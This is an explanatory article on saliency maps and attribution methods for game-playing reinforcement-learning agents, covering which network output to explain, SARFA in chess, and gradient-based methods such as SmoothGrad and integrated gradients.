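# Saliency maps for game-playing neural networks: attributing an action to input pixels and testing whether those pixels influenced it

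## What a saliency map of a game-playing network shows

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of a neural network's input by its importance to one chosen output. Researchers usually display it as a heat map over the input, with bright patches marking high-scoring pixels. The technique comes from work on image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to agents, programs that play a game by taking the screen as input and choosing a move many times a second. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and error, with the game's points as the reward. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 32 works that use saliency maps to explain an agent's choice of action, and noted that most of the experiments use games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console.

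Attribution means assigning scores to inputs, by any method. A high score can be evidence of different things depending on how the network gets from the game to an action, so it helps to follow one decision from start to finish.

### From the game to an action

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, the agent whose design most later work follows. Suppose a DQN is playing Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth and a player scores when the opponent misses. An emulator, a program that imitates the console, stores the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and the score as numbers in memory. The agent cannot read these numbers and receives only the screen, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels that the emulator redraws 60 times a second. Before the agent receives the image, a short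 program converts it to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, which roughly cover the playing area.

One such square does not show which way the ball is moving, so the program stacks the latest four. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this lets the network infer motion without any memory of its own. The input is 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers. The agent usually picks an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so the four images do not come from consecutive frames. In the common variant that *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes, each image is the pixel-by-pixel maximum of two successive frames, and the stack covers 16 frames, about a quarter of a second. A complete saliency map has a score for each pixel in each of the four images, so a picture with a single heatmap has merged some of these scores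 or left them out.

The stack then passes through convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Mnih and colleagues used 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels in the first layer and 32 filters of 4 by 4 in the second, and set negative results to zero after each layer. A layer of 256 units then combines all of the second layer's outputs, and the last layer outputs one number for each available action (4 to 18, depending on the game).

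In a DQN these last numbers are Q-values. An action's Q-value is the network's estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. A policy is the function that maps what an agent observes to a choice of action. Here the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value, apart from an occasional random move to explore.

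Other agents output the policy directly. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, typically trained one network with two kinds of output on top of shared layers. One part, the actor, gives each action $a$ a raw score $z_a$, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

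Because of the shared denominator, raising the logit for "up" also lowers the probability of every other move. The other part, the critic, outputs a single number, the state value $V(s)$: the total future reward the network expects from the current situation $s$ if the agent goes on playing as it does. The two kinds of agent meet in a third quantity, the advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the state value:

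$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. When the Pong ball is still at the far end of the screen, going up and going down may be worth nearly the same. Both advantages are then close to zero, while the state value is high or low depending on how the rally is going. A map of the pixels that matter to the state value can therefore look quite different from a map of those that matter to the move, even for the same network and frame.

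### Three ways to score the pixels

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) aimed to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a classifier's score for a given class, such as a breed of dog. They differentiated the score with respect to the image, which takes one backward pass through the network for all pixels. The size of the derivative at a pixel indicates how strongly the score responds to a very small change there.

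Another family of methods starts from the output score and passes it back through the weights, layer by layer, dividing it at each unit among the inputs that contributed to it until it reaches the pixels. The best-known example is layer-wise relevance propagation, which *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) lists among the techniques related to saliency maps. A third approach alters the input and runs the network again, without using the network's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Nearly half of the works in Saulières's count instead use attention mechanisms, modules that weight parts of the image and that the designer typically builds into the network. The other three approaches work on an already trained agent without such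 a redesign.

In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) designed a network that computes the state value and the advantages in two separate streams, and used derivatives to draw a saliency map for each. In the racing game Enduro, the state-value map highlighted the displayed score and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map highlighted pixels mainly when a car was directly ahead.

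Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, applied the same technique to DQN agents and again found high saliency on the digits of the displayed score. This worried them because in Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a player who clears the wall gets a second one, and only the accumulated score distinguishes the new screen from the old. An agent fitted to the digits might fail there. They concluded that the network bases its estimates on these pixels. They suggested training an agent without them as a further test, but did not run it. Their maps show that the estimate is sensitive to the digits, but not whether the agent would play differently, or worse, without a score on the screen. The word "influence" tends to obscure the difference between affecting the estimate and affecting play.

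### What "the ball influenced the move" can mean

The claim that the ball influenced the agent's move in Pong can be read as a claim about a pixel effect, which is the change in the network's output when only pixels change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) measured pixel effects in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by blurring a small region of the current frame, running the network again and comparing the new logits with the old. Blurring a region that contains the ball makes the ball's exact position uncertain.

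In Pong, while the ball was approaching, the saliency map from Greydanus and colleagues highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They took this as a sign that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits a fully predictable game. That may be right, but the agent's memory could also explain the result. The agent received one frame at a time and carried a memory of earlier frames, and they blurred only the current frame. If the memory already contained the ball's position and speed, blurring one frame would remove little information. Blurring the ball's pixels did have little effect, but this leaves open how much the ball mattered to the move.

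An object effect is the change in the agent's action when the experimenter moves, removes or alters an object in the game itself. To measure the ball's effect, the experimenter would write a new height into the emulator's memory, let the game redraw the screen, and check whether the agent now goes up where it went down before. This edit can change more than the ball's position. If the ball moves only in the newest of the four stacked images, it appears to jump, so its apparent speed changes too. If the game runs on for several frames instead, the computer opponent follows the ball to its new height, and the agent may be reacting to the opponent's paddle.

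On the third reading, the claim is about the effect on play, meaning the change in behaviour or score over an episode. An example is the number of points the agent would lose if the ball were invisible for a whole game. One altered action may not affect the score if the ball is far away and the agent has time to correct it. But small errors can add up and take the agent into positions it would never have reached otherwise.

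A study of the opponent's paddle in Pong shows that these effects can differ in practice. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, with a correlation above 99%. Saliency maps of their agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seems a sensible basis for playing Pong. They then ran the agents in a version of the game where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Scores fell to the level of random play, although the ball was still visible. Another of their agents, which works from a list of objects with the opponent removed, could play both versions, so the game can be played without seeing the opponent.

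*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had given some reason to expect this dependence. Its agents did markedly better against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only part of the time, and the paper suggests that they used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was. Similar dependence also occurs outside Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues report huge drops in score across a set of Atari games when they simplified the games.

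Delfosse and colleagues argue that their result calls into question the faithfulness of such maps, meaning their agreement with what drives the network's output. This seems slightly too harsh, because the maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, and the paddle did matter. But nobody could have told from the maps that the agent would be helpless with the ball alone.

### Where a change enters the system

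Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, drew the whole arrangement as a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In simplified form it reads:

game state → pixels → logits → action

The action then changes the game state, and the chain starts again. The behaviour an observer sees consists of many such rounds.

An intervention sets part of a system to a chosen value and observes what changes. A saliency method that blurs or covers the ball intervenes on the pixels. In the diagram, this adds the experimenter as a second cause of the pixels, alongside the game state that normally determines them. Nothing upstream of the pixels changes, so if the method blurs the ball, the emulator's memory still contains a sharp ball in its old place while the network receives a blurred one. Atrey and colleagues also class derivative-based maps as interventions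 on the pixels, since a derivative describes the response to a very small change in them.

They say such interventions are not "naturalistic", because the altered image need not correspond to any state the game could be in. The network still returns logits for it, as it would for any array of numbers of the right size. But training never tested the network's output on off-distribution images, which are unlike any it was trained on, so that output may reveal little about normal play.

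An intervention on the game state changes the game before the frame is drawn. The game then draws the altered state by its usual rules, so if the ball is moved, every pixel that depends on it changes too. Atrey and colleagues used such interventions to test explanations in Breakout and in Amidar, a maze game. These interventions can be imprecise, because moving one object also changes its distance from all the others. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" when it alters something relevant besides its target.

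The invisible opponent in Pong does not quite fit either description. It changes how the game state is drawn on the screen for the whole game, but the state itself is unchanged and the opponent still returns the ball. Some of the collapse in score could therefore come from the unfamiliar picture rather than the missing information. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it has returned the ball. In that version, the objects all look the same as usual, and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is broken.

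### An exact measurement of a chosen change

Anyone who has a network's weights can measure the pixel effect of any change they can specify. They run the network on the original image and the altered one, with everything else identical, and subtract one output from the other. This takes little compute. Greydanus and colleagues blurred one spot for every five pixels along each side of an 80-by-80 image, so a whole map took about 256 reruns.

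It is difficult to specify which pixels to change and what to replace them with. An input of 28,224 numbers contains about 398 million pairs, as well as larger groups, and the effect of changing two pixels together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Painting over the ball in the background colour removes it from the screen, while a blur leaves a faint ball in an uncertain position, and a grey square adds edges that the network might treat as a new object. Each method gives an exact number, but the three numbers can differ. If the logit for "up" falls when the ball is removed, the agent may still go up, and the fall may be due as much to the altered frame being unusual as to the ball being missing.

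## Choosing which output of the network to explain

A saliency method attributes one number at a time to the input pixels, and a game-playing network produces many. A DQN produces Q-values, while an actor-critic network produces logits, action probabilities and a state value. A researcher can also combine outputs, for instance by subtracting one action's Q-value from another's. The researcher has to choose the number before making any decision about gradients or blurring. If that number has little to do with the move, even an accurate map of it will not explain the move.

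*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things an explanation can be about: an agent's behaviour (the action it takes in a given situation), the outcomes of that behaviour, such as the reward it collects, and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. The paper objects that earlier work often leaves unclear which of these is being explained. Logits and action probabilities describe behaviour, while a state value is a prediction. Q-values are harder to classify because each one is a prediction of reward, but a DQN also chooses its action by comparing them.

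### An example with three actions

Suppose a DQN assigns Q-values of 5.0, 4.8 and 4.7 to three actions, so it takes the first. Its input contains two features, A and B. A feature is any part of the input that an experimenter can remove, such as a ball or a chess piece. Removing A lowers all three Q-values by 3, while removing B lowers only the first, by 0.4.

| Quantity | Original input | A removed | B removed |
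|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of the first action | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| State value (the highest Q-value) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| First action's Q-value minus the mean of all three | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| First action's lead over the second | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Softmax probability of the first action | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Action taken | first | first | second |

A saliency map of the first action's Q-value ranks A far above B, because removing A lowers that value by 3 and removing B lowers it by 0.4. But only removing B changes the agent's action. In a real game, A might be a spare life, which is worth a lot whatever the agent does next, and B might be a prize that the agent can reach only by going left.

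In the last three numerical rows, the features rank in the opposite order. Removing B lowers the softmax probability of the first action by about 0.09, while removing A leaves it unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. Neither order is a mistake, because the top two rows measure how much reward the network expects and the others measure its preference for the first action.

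### State values and Q-values

Greydanus and colleagues drew separate maps for the actor and the critic of the same network and found that they usually highlight very different regions. In Breakout, the trained actor's map highlights the ball and the paddle, while the critic's highlights the upper left corner of the wall, where the agent digs a tunnel so that the ball can bounce around behind the bricks and score quickly. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlights an alien while the agent takes aim, and the critic's map highlights it after the agent fires. The critic's maps alone would therefore give a fair idea of where the agent expects to score, but not of what it uses to choose its actions.

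In an earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey and two co-authors argued that attributing a value function, as a state-value map does, explains neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance.

The value function estimates the return of the agent's original policy, which still receives every feature as input. If an experimenter hides the ball from the critic alone, the estimate may change, but the actor's input still includes the ball, so the agent plays as before. The same paper accepts that attributing the policy explains the agent's decisions, though again not how well the agent performs.

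A value map can teach a chess player something about a position without identifying the move that the engine would choose. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) converted an engine's evaluation of a position into White's probability of winning and divided it among the pieces. He credited each piece with its Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the pieces could be added to a board with only the kings. In one position, a white rook contributes 0.56 to White's side, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes only 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate that White could give in several of the positions with pieces removed.

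A Q-value is the state value plus the advantage, and the state value can be much larger than the advantage. When Wang and colleagues trained an agent on Seaquest, a submarine game, the average state value was about 15, while the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best by about 0.04 on average. A feature that changes the state value by one per cent therefore moves every Q-value by 0.15, nearly four times the average gap between the top two actions. A map of the chosen action's Q-value will mostly show such features. For this reason, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) scored maps separately against the Q-value and the advantage in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*.

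Subtracting the state value from an action's Q-value leaves the advantage, which depends on how the state value is defined. For an agent that always takes the best action, the state value equals the highest Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is zero. It stays at zero under any change to the input too small to alter the choice, so its gradient map would be blank. Wang and colleagues considered this version for their network but preferred to subtract the mean over all actions because that made training more stable. Subtracting the mean also keeps the map from being blank, as in the third row of the table.

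The chosen action's lead in value over a rival is even more closely tied to the decision, because an agent that takes the highest-valued action switches exactly when a rival overtakes the current choice. But someone has to choose which rival to use. The second-best action is the natural candidate, but a change to the input might promote the third instead. Atari games can also have actions with the same effect, such as moving up with and without the fire button pressed. Explaining the lead of one over the other would then explain a difference that doesn't affect the game, and it would make more sense to compare "up" as a group with "down".

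### Why a logit on its own can mislead

Policy networks have a further problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, set out for image classifiers. Take a network with logits $z_a(x)$ for an input image $x$, and add the same function $g(x)$ to all of them. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

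$$\frac{e^{z_a(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_a(x)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(x)}} = \pi(a)$$

The altered network assigns the same probabilities to every action on every image. As a policy it is the same player. But the gradient of each logit has changed:

$$\nabla_x\,[z_a(x)+g(x)] = \nabla_x z_a(x) + \nabla_x g(x)$$

Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, its gradient can put a bright patch almost anywhere. If $g$ depended only on the digits of the displayed score, a map of the logit for "up" would highlight the score in a network whose moves never depend on it.

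*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made such a change to VGG19, a standard image classifier. It produced maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the outputs of a late convolutional layer and draws a coarse heatmap from them. The change badly distorted the maps based on logits but did not alter those based on probabilities.

This was deliberate tampering, and the argument does not establish that ordinary training produces a large shared component, only that nothing in the policy rules one out. An actor's training adjusts it through its probabilities, so the choice of $g$ does not directly affect the training objective. A DQN's training instead fits each Q-value to a quantity of reward, so the part its Q-values share is meaningful as an estimate of how well the game is going, although attributing that part may answer the wrong question.

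The problem also affects maps that use no gradients. Greydanus and colleagues score a blurred region by half the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. They chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper. If the three numbers in the example are logits, removing A changes each by −3 and scores 13.5, although it leaves the policy unchanged. Removing B scores 0.08. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring fixes this, reducing A's score to zero and B's to about 0.05. The raw output of the advantage stream in Wang and colleagues' network needs the same correction, because their formula subtracts the mean over actions and so discards anything the stream adds equally to all of them.

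Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients often pick out sensible objects because a classifier's logits also work as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and the gradients reflect this model. To test this on small photographs, they trained one network with a penalty that improved the implicit model and another with a penalty that made it worse. The first network's gradients were better at identifying pixels that could be removed without loss of accuracy, and the second's were worse. If the same is true of policies, a bright ball in a logit map may partly reflect what game screens usually look like. Srinivas and Fleuret advise avoiding logit gradients where possible and recommend testing maps by changes in probability or accuracy.

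### Probabilities and their own weakness

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, worked out what happens when the target is a probability instead. For a pixel $x_i$, their result can be written as

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial x_i} = \pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

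Only differences between logits appear, so a shared $g$ drops out and a pixel that moves all the logits equally scores zero. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for whole Grad-CAM maps, where the probability map for one class is a weighted sum of the differences between its logit map and those of the other classes. A probability map therefore already compares a class with the others, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

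The factors $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(b)$ make the gradient small when the agent is confident. With two actions, the derivative of $\pi(a)$ with respect to its own logit is $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$, which is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9% sure. So when the Pong ball is about to pass the paddle and only one move can stop it, the gradient map of that move's probability can be nearly black, even though the ball's position determines the choice. If the software then rescales each map to full brightness, this map will look as bright as any other, and the viewer will not know how small the gradients were.

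Taking the logarithm of the probability does not help much, because it only divides the gradient by $\pi(a)$. This divisor is the same for every pixel, so a plain gradient map shows the same pattern. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, since the shared $g$ cancels and no probability multiplies the result.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but say that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. The evidence from classifiers is mixed. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the Grad-CAM family did better when explaining probabilities, methods that add up gradients along a path of images did better with logits, and plain gradient methods did not consistently favour either. Better results with logits in some classifier do not remove the shift problem, though they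 may mean that the shared component was small there.

### SARFA: a score for one chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a score specifically for the action an agent chose. Their main example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish, playing White, moves its bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and a rook. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. The white queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move much worse. Like feature A in the earlier example, it is therefore highlighted both by maps based on the state value and by maps based on the drop in the chosen move's Q-value.

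SARFA compares the Q-values before and after the removal of a feature, using only actions that are legal in both positions. The first term, which Puri and colleagues call specificity, applies a softmax to the Q-values and takes the fall in the probability of the chosen action $\hat a$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Here $s$ is the original state and $s'$ is the state without the feature. For a DQN or a chess engine, this probability only puts the Q-values on a common scale, since the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. In an actor-critic network, the softmax of the logits is the policy itself.

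The second term, relevance, leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the remaining ones, before and after the removal. It measures the difference between these two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

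$K$ is 1 if the alternatives keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

In the example, removing either feature does not change the second and third actions relative to each other, so $K = 1$ for both features. A has $\Delta p = 0$ and scores 0. B has $\Delta p \approx 0.09$ and scores $2 \times 0.09 / 1.09$, or about 0.165. SARFA therefore correctly ranks B above A, unlike the drop in Q-value.

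However, the size of the score depends on the units of the Q-values. Suppose the three Q-values are chess evaluations in pawns. In hundredths of a pawn, the usual unit for engines, they become 500, 480 and 470. The softmax then gives nearly all the probability to the first move, and removing B shifts nearly all of it to the second, so B's score rises from 0.165 to almost 1. A still scores 0. A feature whose removal narrowed the first move's lead from 20 to 10 would also score close to 0, because the first move would keep nearly all the probability. Comparing SARFA maps between agents therefore requires knowing how each agent scales its rewards.

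### What the chess studies measured

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came with no map or with a map from one of three methods: SARFA, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, or an earlier method by Iyer and colleagues that scores a piece by the drop in the chosen move's Q-value.

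| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

Players did better with SARFA maps than with no map, and much worse with either of the older maps than with none. Puri and colleagues explain that the Greydanus maps confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They also write that the Iyer maps were marginally better than no map, but in their figures players did worse with those maps.

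For a second test, they assembled 100 puzzles with a single correct move each and asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that were important for playing it. A majority vote determined which pieces were listed for each puzzle. SARFA matched these lists better than the two older methods did, with an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that a marked piece had a 92% chance of scoring higher than an unmarked one. Removing a random unmarked piece from each board left this value unchanged. The dataset's page, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), presents the lists as a record of what experts attend to.

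The first test measures usefulness to players and the second measures agreement with experts, but neither measures faithfulness. Huber and colleagues make this point about the dataset. A strong player could mark the key pieces by hand without running Stockfish, and those marks would help puzzle-solvers and match the experts very well. If an engine chose the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would show that reason and do badly on both tests. The results are good evidence that people solving a puzzle want a map of the move rather than of the value of the whole position, but weak evidence about what the engine's choice depended on.

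### When a better rival is part of the reason

The relevance term is more questionable than the specificity term. Puri and colleagues justify it with the example of a black pawn on c6 in the same position. Removing this pawn doesn't change the value of the move played, bishop to b6, but raises the value of another, bishop to b4. They conclude that the pawn is irrelevant to the move played and should score low.

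This does not follow if the other move improves enough to become the best. In the example, removing another feature, C, could raise the second action's Q-value from 4.8 to 5.3 and leave the others unchanged. The agent would then take the second action, so C would be as decisive as B. The drop in the first action's Q-value would be zero, so that measure would miss C. SARFA would detect C because raising the second action's Q-value lowers the first action's probability. Here $\Delta p$ is about 0.067, $K$ is 0.97, and the score is about 0.126. The relevance term, $K$, hardly affects the score because the two alternatives to the first action had nearly equal Q-values to begin with.

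It has a large effect when the removal turns a bad alternative into the best move. Suppose a move has 1% of the probability among the alternatives, and removing a piece gives it nearly all of that probability. Then $D_{KL}$ is about 4.6 and $K$ about 0.18, so the score cannot exceed about 0.30, even if the chosen move's probability falls from one to zero. A piece gets the same score if removing it lowers the chosen move's probability by just 18 percentage points and leaves the relative probabilities of the alternatives unchanged. Chess allows many cases like the first, since a position often has dozens of legal moves and, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) warns, moving even one piece usually changes the nature of the position.

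Puri and colleagues found that the harmonic mean of both terms matched the experts' choices better than $\Delta p$ alone. But they had asked the experts for pieces important to playing the correct move, and experts were unlikely to name a pawn whose only role is to spoil a different move. Leaving out the c6 pawn is reasonable for a student who wants to know why the bishop's move to b6 works. Someone who asks why the engine did not play bishop to b4 needs to see the pawn, and would be better served by $\Delta p$ or by the difference between the two moves' scores.

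## Computing a map from gradients

Once a researcher has chosen an output, the network can be treated as a function $F$ that takes the pixel values $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and returns one number, such as the output for "up" minus the output for "down". The methods in this section all score pixels by differentiating $F$, or by a calculation derived from differentiation. They take little compute, but two methods can give the same pixel completely different scores.

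### The plain gradient

The simplest map, which researchers also call a Jacobian map, gives pixel $i$ the score

$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x)}{h}$$

where $x + h e_i$ is the same input with $h$ added to pixel $i$ only. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, in which each pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, with the gradient as its weights:

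$$F(x + \delta) \approx F(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Each score is a derivative, computed from a single frame, that gives the exact rate at which the network's output changes when one pixel changes and every other pixel stays fixed. This differs from a correlation, which is computed across many frames. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together in nearly every frame, so their positions are correlated. If a network used only the opponent's paddle, the ball's pixels would still have a gradient of exactly zero.

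The gradient describes the effect of only very small changes to the pixels. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(z, 0)$, so $F$ is linear only until some unit switches on or off. Moving the ball is a large change, because pixels go from the ball's colour to the background's or the reverse. The formula above still estimates the effect, but the estimate may not be close. The formula does show that the empty pixels just above the ball can matter as much as the ball's own, since they would brighten if the ball moved up. This means a halo around the ball in a gradient map is not necessarily noise.

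One backward pass yields all the scores, but the researcher still has to decide how to display them. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour photographs, kept the largest value across the three channels. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found absolute values clearer for photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, but thought the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. Atari games resemble the digits because each object usually keeps its colour. Smilkov and colleagues also capped the highest one per cent of scores, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

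### Gradient times input, and SmoothGrad

In a linear model without a constant term, the products of weight and pixel value add up to the output, so each product is a natural measure of its pixel's contribution. Gradient times input extends this to deep networks by scoring pixel $i$ as $x_i g_i$. The score estimates how far the output would fall if the pixel were set to zero, and it takes almost no computation beyond the gradient.

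Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, since an edge on the screen produces an edge in the product. The scores also depend on which pixel value is stored as zero. If black is zero, black pixels always score zero. If the software first subtracts the average screen, pixels that match that average get a score of zero instead. Two networks that play identically can therefore get different maps if their designers stored the pixels differently.

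SmoothGrad addresses the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues added noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, and found that the derivative at a single pixel changed significantly although the classifier still gave the right answer. They proposed averaging the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \varepsilon_k\big), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

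Averaging gradients over noisy copies of a frame estimates the gradient of the network's average output around the frame, instead of its output on the frame itself. The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies. Maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and changed little beyond 50 copies, so a map takes about 50 backward passes.

They judged these settings by eye because there was no known right answer, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, so a cleaner map may not be more faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies another problem, which is that the added noise pushes some pixel values outside their permitted range and makes the map noisier. Most of the Breakout screen is black, the lowest permitted value, so the noise would make about half of the values there negative unless the software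 clips them. Noisy frames are also off-distribution for an agent trained on clean ones.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A small change may have no effect where a large one would. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

For positive inputs, the output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so at $x = 2$ both the gradient and gradient times input are 0. Suppose $x$ is the brightness of the ball and the network only needs the ball to be bright enough to detect. Dimming the ball slightly doesn't change the output, as the gradient predicts, but removing it takes the output from 1 to 0, which the gradient doesn't show. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because few noisy copies reach the part of the function that slopes. With noise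 at 20 per cent of the range from 0 to 2, about 0.6 per cent of the copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients over a large change. The researcher picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, and moves from it to the actual frame in a straight line:

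$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying by $2 - 0$ gives 1.

That is exactly $f(2) - f(0)$, and the match is no accident. The scores always satisfy a property called completeness:

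$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If $F$ is the lead of "up" over "down", the scores add up to the lead on this frame minus the lead on the baseline. If $F$ is a single logit, the scores also include any change common to all the logits. Software approximates the integral by a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral. If the scores don't add up to the expected difference, the researcher should use more gradients.

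Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where $x_1$ is always the smaller, so $x_1$ receives the whole output of 1 and $x_2$ receives nothing. The Shapley value averages over both orders of switching the inputs from their baseline values and gives each one half, which also adds up to 1. Setting $x_2$ alone to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, so a pixel can score zero under integrated gradients even when removing it would change the output.

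Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from the baseline, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still depends on assumptions despite such uniqueness results, because these results fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

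### The black baseline and the tunnel in Breakout

The usual baseline for images is black. In Breakout, a tunnel through the wall consists of missing bricks, which the game draws as black background. For these pixels $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are both zero, so integrated gradients multiplies its integral by zero, and gradient times input multiplies the gradient by zero. Both methods give the tunnel a score of exactly zero, however the agent uses it. But the critic of Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agent responds strongly to the area around the tunnel.

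A single pixel is enough to show the problem. Let $b$ be 1 if the brick is there and 0 if it is gone, and suppose the state value is $V(b) = 1 - b$, so a gap has a value of 1. The table compares this pixel with the saturated one.

| Method | Saturation: $f$ at $x = 2$ | Tunnel: $V$ at $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | about 0.006 | −1 |
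| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | 0 | 1 |

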